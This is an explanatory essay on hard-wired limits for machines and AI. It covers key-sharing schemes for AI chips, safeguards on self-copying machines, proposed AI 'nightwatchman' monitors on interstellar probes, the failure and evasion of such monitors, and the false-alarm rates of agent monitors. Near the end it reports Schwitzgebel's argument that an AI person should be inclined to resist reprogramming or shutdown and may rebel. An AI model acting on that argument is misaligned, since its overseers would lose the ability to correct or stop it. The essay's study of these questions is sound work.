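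These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, which Clipper's were not. If any two of the manufacturer, the delivery company and the city could sign a change to the delivery robot's limits, the manufacturer and the company could raise its speed without the city's consent, and both profit from faster robots. Any increase in speed would therefore have to require the city's signature.

Aarne and Petrie add several safeguards. Each update expires after a set time, so an owner cannot stay on old rules that suit him. When an update expires, the chip falls back on a permanent baseline ruleset, which also acts as a kind of "bill of rights" for its owner. The approvers can also adopt rules about future rules, such as a ratchet, which lets a rule move in only one direction. A treaty might use one to let its members lower a ceiling on training runs but never raise it.

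An update with a limited lifetime works like a licence, so a government can gain leverage by refusing to approve the next one. Suppose the current rules expire in December and one of the five governments refuses to approve any successor. Every chip would drop to the baseline in January, so that government could slow down everyone else's AI work. The scheme can remove this threat by extending the current rules when the approvers disagree, but a member who likes those rules can then keep them by refusing to agree to new ones. Aarne and Petrie also discuss accepting such vetoes instead of designing around them.

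A mistaken rule would be slow to correct under any of these versions. If a rule wrongly blocked hospital software, a manufacturer might fix it within a day, but five governments might need longer than that just to arrange a meeting.

Sharing the keys achieves little if one member secretly built a weakness into the chip. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. For the enclosure, they prefer to have rival countries design it together and justify every choice, because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a physical defence works than that software does.

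If the rivals cannot cooperate, two blocs could each make their own guarantee processor. The device would lock if the two outputs differed, since there would be no third processor to form a majority. Either bloc could therefore stop the chip by making its processor's output differ. The second processor might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject having the blocs make each other's guarantee processors. A bloc that made its rival's processors could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

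### From policies to protocols

All these arrangements make a few keyholders responsible for what many machines can do. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that governance should move in this direction anyway. Laws on AI rely on a developer or operator whom an authority can order to comply. Hu and Rong describe agents for which this does not work, because the agents run on computers rented from strangers, hold their own cryptocurrency and pay their own bills. They call it the accountability gap when nobody can find a responsible person, and the incapacitation gap when the person is known but cannot change the running system.

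Their example of the second problem is Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments. A court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running on the Ethereum blockchain because it had no keyholder whom a court could order to stop it. A mistake or crime in such a system can continue after everyone responsible for it is gone.

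Hu and Rong's answer draws on the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that create one. People could drive without speed limits, but chess wouldn't exist without its rules, and sliding a bishop sideways isn't a chess move. Hu and Rong want governments to rely less on telling agents what they may do and more on protocols that determine which actions are possible. Governments would then direct their rules at the people who build the underlying technology instead of the agents that use it.

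The comparison with chess fits a signed licence well, since a file without the right signature isn't a licence at all. It fits gears less well, because gears physically prevent a movement rather than define one. The practical argument holds in both cases, as long as somebody can find the builders. Few companies design leading AI chips, so a government can find them. But Hu and Rong point out that a desktop computer can now run a useful model with 27 billion parameters, and no central authority would see it. Some of the agents they describe run inside trusted execution environments, which hide the agents' work even from the machine's administrator. This protection can stop an owner from interfering with a monitor, but it can also stop anyone from interfering with an agent.

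Hu and Rong recognise that control over technical design could become unaccountable power, and set four conditions for that control: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. The quorum scheme for AI chips does best on transparency. Its members could publish the rules, the processor's design and every signed update, and an owner could check that her chip had received the same update as everyone else's. Clipper failed the transparency condition because its encryption method was secret.

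Rules are legitimate only if the people subject to them have in some way authorised them. Five governments that sign a treaty have a reasonable claim to set rules for chips in their own countries. But a hospital in a sixth country that buys the same chips would be subject to rules approved by governments it had no part in choosing. Giving every country a key would answer that objection, but changing the rules would be almost impossible if all of the nearly two hundred keyholders had to agree.

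A rule is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it and get it changed. Expiry dates help, because the approvers have to reconsider the rules at every renewal. But if a chip wrongly blocked a company's harmless work, the company would need a court or panel with the power to make the approvers sign an exception, and a signature scheme cannot provide one.

Non-domination comes from republican political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do. No member of the quorum could impose a rule alone, so by this standard the scheme is better than control by a single manufacturer or government. But the members could still agree to restrict everyone else. Aarne and Petrie accept that outsiders can trust chips checked by two rival blocs only if the blocs do not collude.

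The baseline ruleset is the main protection against that, since it sets the minimum that any owner can be left with. A generous baseline would keep the hospital's software running through a dispute between the approvers, but it would do the same for a junta that had seized a data centre.

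## Can the limits survive copying, self-repair and distance?

Every scheme for sharing keys depends on the keyholders being able to reach the machines, and on the next machines coming from a factory that somebody can inspect. A machine that builds its own successors far from its keyholders meets neither condition. If a delivery robot with slow gears built another robot, the new one would have whatever gears the first one fitted. A public key in read-only memory lasts only as long as its chip, and a successor's chip could hold a different key or none. Self-repair raises the same problem more slowly, because a machine that replaces its own worn parts will eventually replace the part that limits it.

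### Machines without their own plans

Engineers first worked on this problem for microscopic machines, which some people feared might copy themselves out of control. Most early designs for self-copying machines stored a complete set of plans on board. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe an alternative called the broadcast architecture, which Eric Drexler outlined in 1992 and Merkle developed. It keeps the plans in one central computer, which sends simple instructions to a very large number of "constructors" that do the building. Each constructor can do little more than move an arm one nanometre to the left when it receives a signal.

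A constructor that loses the signal stops, because it has no instructions of its own for building anything, including itself. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" for this reason, particularly when the central computer is a large machine under direct human control. The lack of onboard plans is a substrate-level constraint, because a software fault cannot make a constructor follow plans it does not have.

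Both men also helped to draft guidelines for the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology. Under these guidelines, which began with a workshop in 1999, machines that do carry their own blueprints should encrypt them. A copying error in an unencrypted blueprint might produce a machine that works but lacks one safety check, and all its descendants would lack it too. With suitable encryption, one wrong digit turns the whole decrypted blueprint into nonsense, so the faulty copy cannot build anything and the machines cannot evolve by accident.

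Freitas and Merkle list other measures from the guidelines, including termination dates, audit trails and dependence on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. Such a vitamin can cap the number of copies. If each copy needs one gram and the first machine carries a kilogram, there can be at most a thousand copies.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recommends layering several such controls, such as encrypted instructions for a machine that stores none of its own. But he accepts that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can circumvent most of them. He also points out that a ban that is 99.99 percent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignore it. Those few people matter more with self-copying machines than with most others, because a single machine can become millions.

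These measures suit a factory better than a space probe. Light takes about 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so a constructor there would wait more than eight years for a reply to a question. The probe could carry the central computer, but then the plans would be on board again, and anyone who took over the computer could copy the probe. Colonists with centuries to experiment would probably also learn to make the vitamin. The probe would have to carry something trustworthy to guard the plans.

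### Forethought's proposal

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

Forethought does not claim to have invented the idea. It quotes a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Drexler and Dalrymple, who conceived the flexHEG, were considering a very similar idea in 2022.

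The proposal assumes that star systems can defend themselves, so conquest is not the main worry. A single rogue system could still do enormous harm. Its inhabitants might race to seize unclaimed stars and burn much of the stars' energy to speed up their probes. They might create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, behind defences that nobody could breach. Or they might destroy everyone, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the most advanced technology could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

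Governments on Earth mostly deter crimes by punishing them afterwards, which works only if news of the crime arrives while a response is still useful. Past empires stayed intact with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long, and one to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years.

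Pursuing a rogue probe is no easier. Suppose one leaves a star ten light-years from the nearest enforcers and heads directly away from them at half the speed of light. They see it leave ten years later and immediately send a pursuer at 90 percent of the speed of light. The pursuer catches up 47.5 years after the escape, when the probe has travelled nearly 24 light-years. If the probe also travels at 90 percent of the speed of light, the pursuer never catches it. It's also unclear who would take on the pursuit, since each system might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the job to another.

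Existing space law depends on supervision that distance rules out. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" for private missions, and lets states visit each other's installations with reasonable notice. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, doubts that inspectors could make such visits between stars. On a strict reading, the treaty also bans weapons throughout interstellar space, so a nightwatchman that might have to stop a launch by force would need an exception.

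The nightwatchman's task is to prevent the offence in its own star system, so it would need a decisive advantage over everyone else there. That's easy while the colony is one small probe, but harder once it has its own factories and AIs. The nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth and audit how people used computing power. It would also make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or lacked the power to interfere with it.

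No probe could leave the system unless it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. This rule makes the limit hereditary. The parent's nightwatchman checks the child before departure, and the child's nightwatchman does the same for the next generation, without involving Earth.

Forethought adds that a nightwatchman could optionally collect taxes for public goods, such as defence against aliens, and enforce contracts between distant parties. For example, Earl on Earth might agree to use some of his resources for a project that Andy in Andromeda values, if Andy does the same for him. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep contributing for about two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman beside Andy could enforce the agreement from the first day.

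### Simple device or intelligent monitor

A designer might prefer something simpler than a superintelligence, such as a small circuit in the colony's rocket engines that blocks ignition unless the new probe carries an identical circuit and a correctly signed set of rules. Engineers could test this launch lock exhaustively and copy it exactly.

The lock controls only the engines that contain it. Colonists could build another engine on the far side of the planet and leave out the lock, and the original lock could not detect it. In Anderson's terms, the lock is small enough to verify but not always invoked. Over thousands of years, somebody would probably also find a way to tamper with it.

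A nightwatchman could notice the second engine, recognise a weapon nobody had thought of and respond to an attacker who changed tactics. But like any AI judge, it fails Anderson's size condition. It also has to remain trustworthy for as long as the colony lasts. If it learns from experience, two copies in different systems may come to interpret the same rule differently. If it cannot learn, its opponents have unlimited time to find a case it handles badly.

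Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make a nightwatchman reliable enough, but accepts that nobody can achieve this today. If engineers cannot guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules, Forethought would probably oppose the idea.

The two designs could also work together. Simple circuits could hold the nightwatchman's rules and check that each new copy is exact, while the nightwatchman judged whether a construction project was a disguised launch site. The nightwatchman could also run a broadcast architecture, keeping the plans for probes to itself and sending the colony's factories one instruction at a time. A factory that broke away would then have its machines but not the plans. This would mainly delay the colonists, since they could eventually design their own probe.

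### Updating rules across light-years

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. This makes the update key even more valuable than it is on Earth. Suppose a thief uses the key to broadcast a false rule, and the rightful holders notice and send a correction a year later. The correction travels no faster than the false rule, so every colony obeys the false rule for a year, whether it is four light-years away or forty thousand.

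If every nightwatchman waited ten years before applying an update, a correction that left Earth a year after the update would always arrive before the update was applied. The wait would also delay a genuine warning about a new danger, though Forethought expects scientists to have found all such dangers before the first probes leave. Eventually the expansion of the universe will carry the most distant settlements out of reach of any message, and their rules will become permanent.

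Forethought lists this kind of permanence among the proposal's main drawbacks. Original rules that are too broad or too hard to change may prevent moral and social progress, but somebody will evade or rewrite rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought therefore wants people to settle the rules only after long reflection, even if that delays expansion into space.

### The arithmetic of inheritance

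Suppose that each time a probe builds a copy, there is a small chance ε that the copy leaves without a working monitor. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies escapes is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε = 10⁻⁹ and N = 10¹⁰, the expected number of failures is ten, and the formula gives

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995

or more than 99.99 percent. Ten billion copies would not take many generations. If every probe builds one copy in each generation, the population doubles each time and passes ten billion after 34 generations. Any particular probe has at most 34 acts of copying in its ancestry, so the chance that one of them lost the monitor is only about 1 in 30 million. Nearly every lineage is safe, yet an escape somewhere is almost certain.

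To keep the overall chance at 1 percent for ten billion copies, ε would have to be one in a trillion. Forethought sets a similar standard: the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. But it considers billions of galaxies with millions of settled systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems. Keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would then require an ε of about 10⁻¹⁷.

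The monitors also have to keep working after they arrive. A hundred billion of them running for a billion years each would accumulate 10²⁰ years of operation. For the expected number of failures in that time to be only 0.01, each monitor's chance of failing in a given year would have to be 10⁻²².

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, applies the same reasoning to star systems. If each one has even a tiny chance of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, then with enough systems and enough time a disaster becomes practically certain. Michael St Jules objected in a comment on the essay that Stone was treating the risks as more independent than they are. He compared the situation to tossing a coin that may have heads on both sides, in which case no number of tosses will produce tails.

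His objection greatly changes the calculation. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that their design can never lose its monitor, and that if they are wrong, ε is one in a billion. The chance of an escape among ten billion copies is then about 1 percent, compared with 99.99 percent if ε were certain to be one in a billion. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point in the same discussion. The true failure rate has to be extraordinarily low, but people don't need to be equally confident that it is. Stone replied that a galactic civilisation would have to know which coin it had, and he was not sure how it could find out.

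### Error correction and mutual inspection

Copying the monitor's software exactly is the easy part. The builder can check a new copy by comparing its 256-bit fingerprint with the original's. A randomly damaged copy would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching. Error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to reconstruct damaged parts, can preserve the software on a long journey.

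The chip that runs the software is harder to check, because somebody has to inspect a physical object. Suppose one new monitor in a thousand has a serious fault, and three inspectors each miss one fault in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, one copy in a trillion leaves with a faulty monitor, and the chance of an escape among ten billion copies is about 1 percent. But if one fault in a million is of a kind that no inspector can detect, at least one copy in a billion leaves with a faulty monitor however many inspectors there are, and an escape is again nearly certain.

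Forethought discusses a similar problem. If all nightwatchmen are identical, a single bug could affect every settled system, but if they differ, at least one design is more likely to be flawed, and one flawed design may be enough to destroy everybody. If ten designs each have an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10 percent.

Designers could avoid part of this trade-off by putting several monitor designs in every probe, much as Petrie would mix several kinds of security block in one chip. If every monitor had to approve a launch, a rogue probe could leave only if all the designs were flawed, but one faulty monitor could block every harmless launch.

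Several monitors could also repair one another. A sealed monitor that disables itself when anyone opens it resists tampering well, but on a journey of a thousand years something inside it will almost certainly break. Suppose a probe carries three monitors, each with a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, and the survivors rebuild a failed one by the end of that year. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, which adds up to about 0.8 percent over a thousand years. With five monitors, the thousand-year chance falls to about 1 in 300,000. This assumes that the monitors don't share a fault and that spare materials never run out.

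Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose mutual inspection as a defence against dangerous nanotechnology on Earth. Many automated watchers would monitor one another as well as everyone else, and act immediately against any watcher that malfunctioned. They want the design to be open to public examination, and stress that it would require computers much more secure than today's. Nightwatchmen within a star system could inspect one another in the same way, since messages there take hours at most. Jacobstein compared such arrangements to an immune system and warned that an intruder might turn the defences against the machines they protect.

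### Could the neighbours contain an escapee?

If monitored neighbours stopped 99 percent of escapes before they did any harm, an ε of one in a billion would effectively fall to one in a hundred billion. The chance of an uncontained escape among ten billion copies would fall from over 99.99 percent to about 9.5 percent. Whether neighbours could stop that many escapes depends mainly on what the escaped copies did.

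Containment is most likely to work against a probe that only tries to take more territory. If all the surrounding stars are settled and defence is easier than attack in space, the escaped probe cannot take any of them and is confined to its own system. Lukas Finnveden, another of Stone's critics, thinks an advanced civilisation could watch for hostile self-copying machines and destroy their weapons before they became too dangerous. Stone believes the attacker will have the advantage, because destructive technology has always outpaced defence. Finnveden's best guess is that the defender will, partly because a distant attacker has to aim a narrow beam or projectile at a target that can keep moving unpredictably.

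Even if Finnveden is right, containment works better in the middle of a settled region than at its edge, where an escaped probe has unclaimed stars ahead of it. Most new probes would be built to settle those stars, so copying failures would tend to occur where neighbours could do least about them.

Neighbours cannot help against vacuum decay. It spreads at light speed, so nobody can see it coming and no warning can outrun it. Jacob Watts suggested to Stone that a weaker monitor that only alerted others to dangerous activity might be enough. Stone doubted that help could arrive before somebody triggered the decay. A monitor guarding against vacuum decay has to be able to prevent it by itself.

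Strong defences make suffering harder to prevent because they also protect whoever is causing it. Aviel Parrack, whom Forethought credits with an earlier version of its idea, pointed out that neighbours might have strong reasons to intervene but be unable to get past the defences.

### Does settling other stars make enforcement impossible?

Stone sets six conditions for a system of government that could prevent these disasters. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every route to catastrophe, observe everyone who might take one, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to extend to any alien civilisations it met. Stone says the conditions about knowledge and power "basically describe God", and wants a ban on interstellar travel until somebody can meet all six.

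Finnveden replied that people would probably find a solution if settlement clearly threatened everyone, and endorsed another commenter's suggestion that AI monitors could travel with the settlers. He expects interstellar travel to be slow and difficult enough that very capable AIs will be developed first and have plenty of time to work on the problem. Sending monitors answers the objection that nobody could supervise the settlers, but it relies on the AIs themselves being trustworthy. Stone's position is less absolute than his title suggests, since he later explained that "probably" meant just over 50 percent.

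Ord takes the objection more seriously than Finnveden does. He had long thought that a common constitution could bind all settlements, but he now sees that the risk of accidents grows with the number of settlements, even when every one is well governed. He illustrates this with a model in which each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Extra planets help at first, because people from surviving planets can resettle dead ones. The risk that everyone dies is lowest with about six planets, at roughly 7 in a million per century. With a million planets, it reaches 63 percent.

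His numbers are arbitrary, but they are a reason to consider another kind of limit. Ord proposes that almost no settlement should be capable of causing a galaxy-wide disaster. Some settlements could have no people and only harvest energy. In others, people could live in virtual worlds that machines maintain, with no way to affect anything outside. This would limit the inhabitants as slow gears limit the delivery robot, but the machines running the virtual worlds would still need their own limit.

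A nightwatchman would also have to be ready in time. Forethought would exempt slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves, but it warns against sending nightwatchmen after a fast, self-copying probe, because the probe might outrun or overpower them. Stone is less worried about an early, slow mission. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take 424 years to reach the nearest star, and one that left 300 years later at 10 percent would arrive about 80 years before it. Stone suggests, while conceding that the plan has "bad vibes", that the later ship could offer the settlers a nightwatchman when they arrived.

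## What do built-in limits cost in freedom?

If a nightwatchman wrongly stopped a harmless probe, the colonists would lose their journey and nobody nearby could overrule it. Limits on ordinary machines cause similar losses. A false alarm or an expired licence stops an agent from doing permitted work. A sealed chip stops its owner from repairing it or using it as she likes. If agents ever have interests of their own, a limit may also wrong the agent.

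### Work lost to false alarms

Suppose a company's software agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are forbidden. A monitor detects 99 percent of the forbidden actions and wrongly stops 0.1 percent of the permitted ones. On an average day it makes

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 correct stops

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 wrongful stops

Only about one stop in a hundred is justified, because forbidden actions are rare. Catching more of them would hardly help, since even catching every one would produce only 10 correct stops. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, a hundredth of its original value, for wrongful stops to be no more common than correct ones.

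How much a wrongful stop matters depends on what happens next. A coding agent may try another command. If a person has to spend two minutes on each stop, the company loses 33 hours of work a day. A delivery robot that halts halfway across a road may also be in danger.

The coding agent Claude Code has a monitor of this kind. In its "auto mode", AI classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic, its developer, calls this a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to the blog gu-log (2026). At those rates, the monitor would wrongly block about 4,000 actions a day at the company in the example and correctly block about 8. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it is based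 on only 52 cases, and the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent.

The monitor works in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the real actions and missed 6.6 percent of the bad ones. In the example, adding the second stage would prevent about 81,000 wrongful stops a day and let through one more forbidden action. That is probably a good trade if the agent might delete a draft, but probably not if it might delete a hospital's records.

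In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering team at one customer reports that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is effective without slowing down legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so it can't show how much legitimate work the monitor stopped.

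Drivers may face the same problem. A 2021 law required NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to mandate technology in new cars that stops impaired people from driving. In its progress report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA warned that even with 99.9 percent accuracy, the technology could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. These errors include both failing to stop drunk drivers and wrongly stopping sober ones. NHTSA knew of no technology claimed to come close to the accuracy needed. A sober driver whose car won't start late at night may have no other way home.

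A failure at the licensing office can stop every robot on the same morning as their licences expire, whereas false alarms stop robots one at a time. Longer licences reduce this risk. If each robot holds a seven-day licence and renews it every day, the office can be out of action for six days before any robot stops. However, a thief could use a stolen robot for up to a week after the office refused to renew its licence.

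### AI chips and personal computers

Owners may object to a limit even when it works perfectly. The largest recent argument about this is over Plan A, the policies that the AI Futures Project recommends in its scenario *AI 2040*. Critics called the plan a global panopticon. It would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

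Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate other industries this way. His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep the drugs secure and accept inspections. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people who have nothing to do with Xanax never notice the rules. Alexander expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how heavily it is regulated, and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

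The comparison is good evidence that inspecting a few factories needn't lead to dictatorship, but it is less reassuring about customers' privacy. Alexander mentions that pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A similar system for chips would not affect most people, but it would keep a record of anyone who bought a powerful computer.

Plan A would not restrict personal computers at first. An H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one, and Alexander reports an estimate that training one leading AI model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. But if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, Plan A suggests capping production, redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. Without an economic boom caused by AI, production would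 reach that level in the mid-2030s.

The redesign alarmed some of Alexander's readers. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten, who runs a home computer built from old server parts, did not want "DRM on my hardware". DRM (digital rights management) technology controls what buyers can do with their purchases. He could accept limits on machines too powerful to run at home, as long as the threshold rose as technology improved.

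His condition matters because chips get cheaper so quickly. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. After ten years, the power of a $40,000 chip would cost

$40,000 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ $1,130

which is within reach of many hobbyists. A fixed threshold would therefore start by covering data centres and end up covering bedrooms. A threshold that rose every year would spare the hobbyist, but if the danger comes from a fixed amount of computing, it would also let more people reach that amount.

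Other commenters doubted that anyone could separate AI chips from the rest, because graphics and AI both rely on matrix multiplication. One defender of regulation answered that laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the number of rodent hairs that American food inspectors allow in apple butter. A critic replied that people will pay for more computing power, unlike rodent hair, so manufacturers would design chips just below the line and regulators would keep moving it. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* gives the critic some support. It found that some gaming chips can already do work that normally needs data-centre chips, and that export controls largely exempt them.

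### What digital locks have done to owners

In 2021 Nvidia added a lock to its gaming chips that detected when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their mining speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the lock from the first model that had it, and by May 2022 outside programmers had defeated it completely. A lock against AI training would be harder to make work, because training programs vary more than Ethereum mining did and governments might try to break it.

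Digital locks have also restricted people who never intended to do what the locks were meant to prevent. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on buyers' computers. The software hid itself so well that it created a security hole, which criminals used to hide their own programs, and Sony BMG had to recall the discs.

American law makes it illegal to break many such locks, even on a machine the user owns. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a tractor. Farmers therefore needed an official exemption, granted in 2015, before they could legally bypass a tractor's lock to repair it. The government reconsiders such exemptions every three years, and they don't allow anyone to sell tools for bypassing the locks. A farmer who can't make such a tool may still have to wait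 for the manufacturer's mechanic during the harvest.

These examples show how a lock built for one purpose can end up blocking repairs and competition. They are weaker evidence against limits that protect other people. Sony BMG's lock protected the company's income, while a delivery robot's speed limit protects pedestrians. The robot's owner has a strong claim to be allowed to replace its battery or change its route, but a much weaker one to make it go faster. Its maker should therefore seal the speed checker and leave the battery compartment open.

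### Who gets to see what the agent does?

Privacy is a separate question from modification, because a regulator can watch a machine without changing it. Alexander points out that AI companies already watch their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account months earlier over violent posts. About a dozen of its staff had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. Alexander notes that Plan A calls for consumer AI services that keep no record of what users type.

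*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that this promise is weak. Inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres and could read everything that people send to AI systems. The plan would limit services that keep no records to the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, services with a partial, probabilistic guarantee of privacy to 100 million, and services with no guarantee to 100 billion. If all three groups reached their caps, about 99.9 percent of the computing power would carry no guarantee of privacy. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so users would have few private alternatives.

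The critique also warns that nothing would force governments to keep even this promise. Each could disable the other's chips in response to a breach of the agreement on AI development, but neither would lose anything by reading its own citizens' messages. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private computing. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control the most powerful AI. He may be right, but comparing Plan A with other bad outcomes doesn't supply the missing protection against governments reading their citizens' messages.

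Alexander himself considers the ban on open-weight models a loss of freedom. He also worries that a less idealistic government could pass the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

Built-in limits could make some of this monitoring unnecessary. An inspector who could trust a guarantee processor's certificate would not need to read the messages. Until somebody builds such a processor, governments that want to verify an agreement will have to use methods that expose more information.

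### What an agent with interests could lose

There is no good reason to think that today's delivery robots mind their speed limits. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether a future AI could have interests that matter morally, and about how anyone would find out. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) ask what designers would owe to an AI that deserved as much moral consideration as a human being.

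One of their examples is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built for a scientific mission that ends inside the Sun. Its first thought is to dive in. The mission takes three days, and the probe enjoys every minute and believes it chose freely. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways to live and eventually chooses the same mission. By the end the two may be identical except for their memories, but only Second Probe had a real opportunity to want something else.

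Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that an AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have time to explore those values and perhaps change them, which they call the Value-Openness Design Policy. Under a companion policy, such an AI should also appreciate its own worth. This rules out a robot butler that would happily burn off its legs to make its owner smile.

The philosopher Steve Petersen sees nothing wrong with creating an AI servant that enjoys its work, such as washing dishes, if it would still want to do that work after careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that a human dishwasher had a childhood in which to develop other ambitions, while an AI designed to adopt its owner's every wish never gets the chance to form wishes of its own.

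On this view, a limit outside the agent's reasoning may be less objectionable than training the agent to love obedience. Keeping the limit separate from the reasoning appeals to safety engineers, and it also leaves the reasoning unchanged. A robot with slow gears can still decide that its speed limit is foolish and say so.

Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that an AI with the moral standing of a person must be able to reject its designers' values and rebel, even violently, if people oppress it badly enough. He also argues that it should be inclined to resist attempts to reprogram it or shut it down. With an off-switch in its hardware, such an AI could still hate its situation but would be powerless to change it, so his argument counts against the switch even if the AI's values are entirely its own.

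He accepts one kind of exception. If all of humanity were at risk and only a safe, obedient AI person could save it, designers could set the rule aside. Schwitzgebel and Garza also admit that an AI with open values might be much less useful and much more dangerous than one with fixed values, and that it might be wise never to create AIs that deserve such freedom. They advise anyone who wants a controllable machine to build one that clearly has no claim to human-like rights.

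*Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, 2025) finds a "moderately strong" tension between the two aims. Safety researchers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down, and doing the same to people would raise serious ethical questions. The paper recommends looking first for measures that serve both aims. Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* also finds a partial tension, and argues that restricting behaviour could harm near-future AIs if they turn out to have welfare.

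### Laws that bind free people

The best reply is that free people live under limits too. A law against assault doesn't make anyone a slave, and a human driver has no right to drive at 80 km/h past a school. If an AI person deserves equal treatment, it can hardly object to a rule that applies equally to everyone. Many lorry drivers already work with speed limiters, and NHTSA is studying technology that would put a built-in limit in every new car.

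The reply works for rules against harming others, but not for many other rules. No free person accepts a device that stops her from leaving her job or criticising her employer. A useful test for any limit on an AI person is whether people would accept the same limit on themselves in the same circumstances. A ban on ramming pedestrians easily passes this test, but a licence that the owner can withdraw whenever the AI refuses an order does not.

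AIs' circumstances may differ from humans' in ways that justify special limits. In *New in Draft*, a 2026 post, Schwitzgebel considers AI persons that can duplicate themselves. One could create a million copies just before a census, and each copy might claim a vote and public benefits. Even if each AI could copy itself only once a year, the population could double annually and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel considers imposing burdens and delays like those of human parenthood, although the AIs might find this needlessly restrictive. Humans don't need such a rule because pregnancy and childhood already slow their reproduction.

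A monitor that enforces only rules against harm resembles the nightwatchman state, or minimal state, that Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The resemblance is closest for a simple device such as a speed checker, which limits how fast the robot moves but not where it goes or why.

A minimal state mostly punishes people after they break the law, while a monitor makes the offence impossible. Civil rights campaigners openly broke unjust laws and accepted the penalty in order to get them changed, which an agent with a perfect monitor could not do. A monitor that can recognise fraud also has to read the agent's messages, which a minimal state would have no right to do without good grounds for suspicion.

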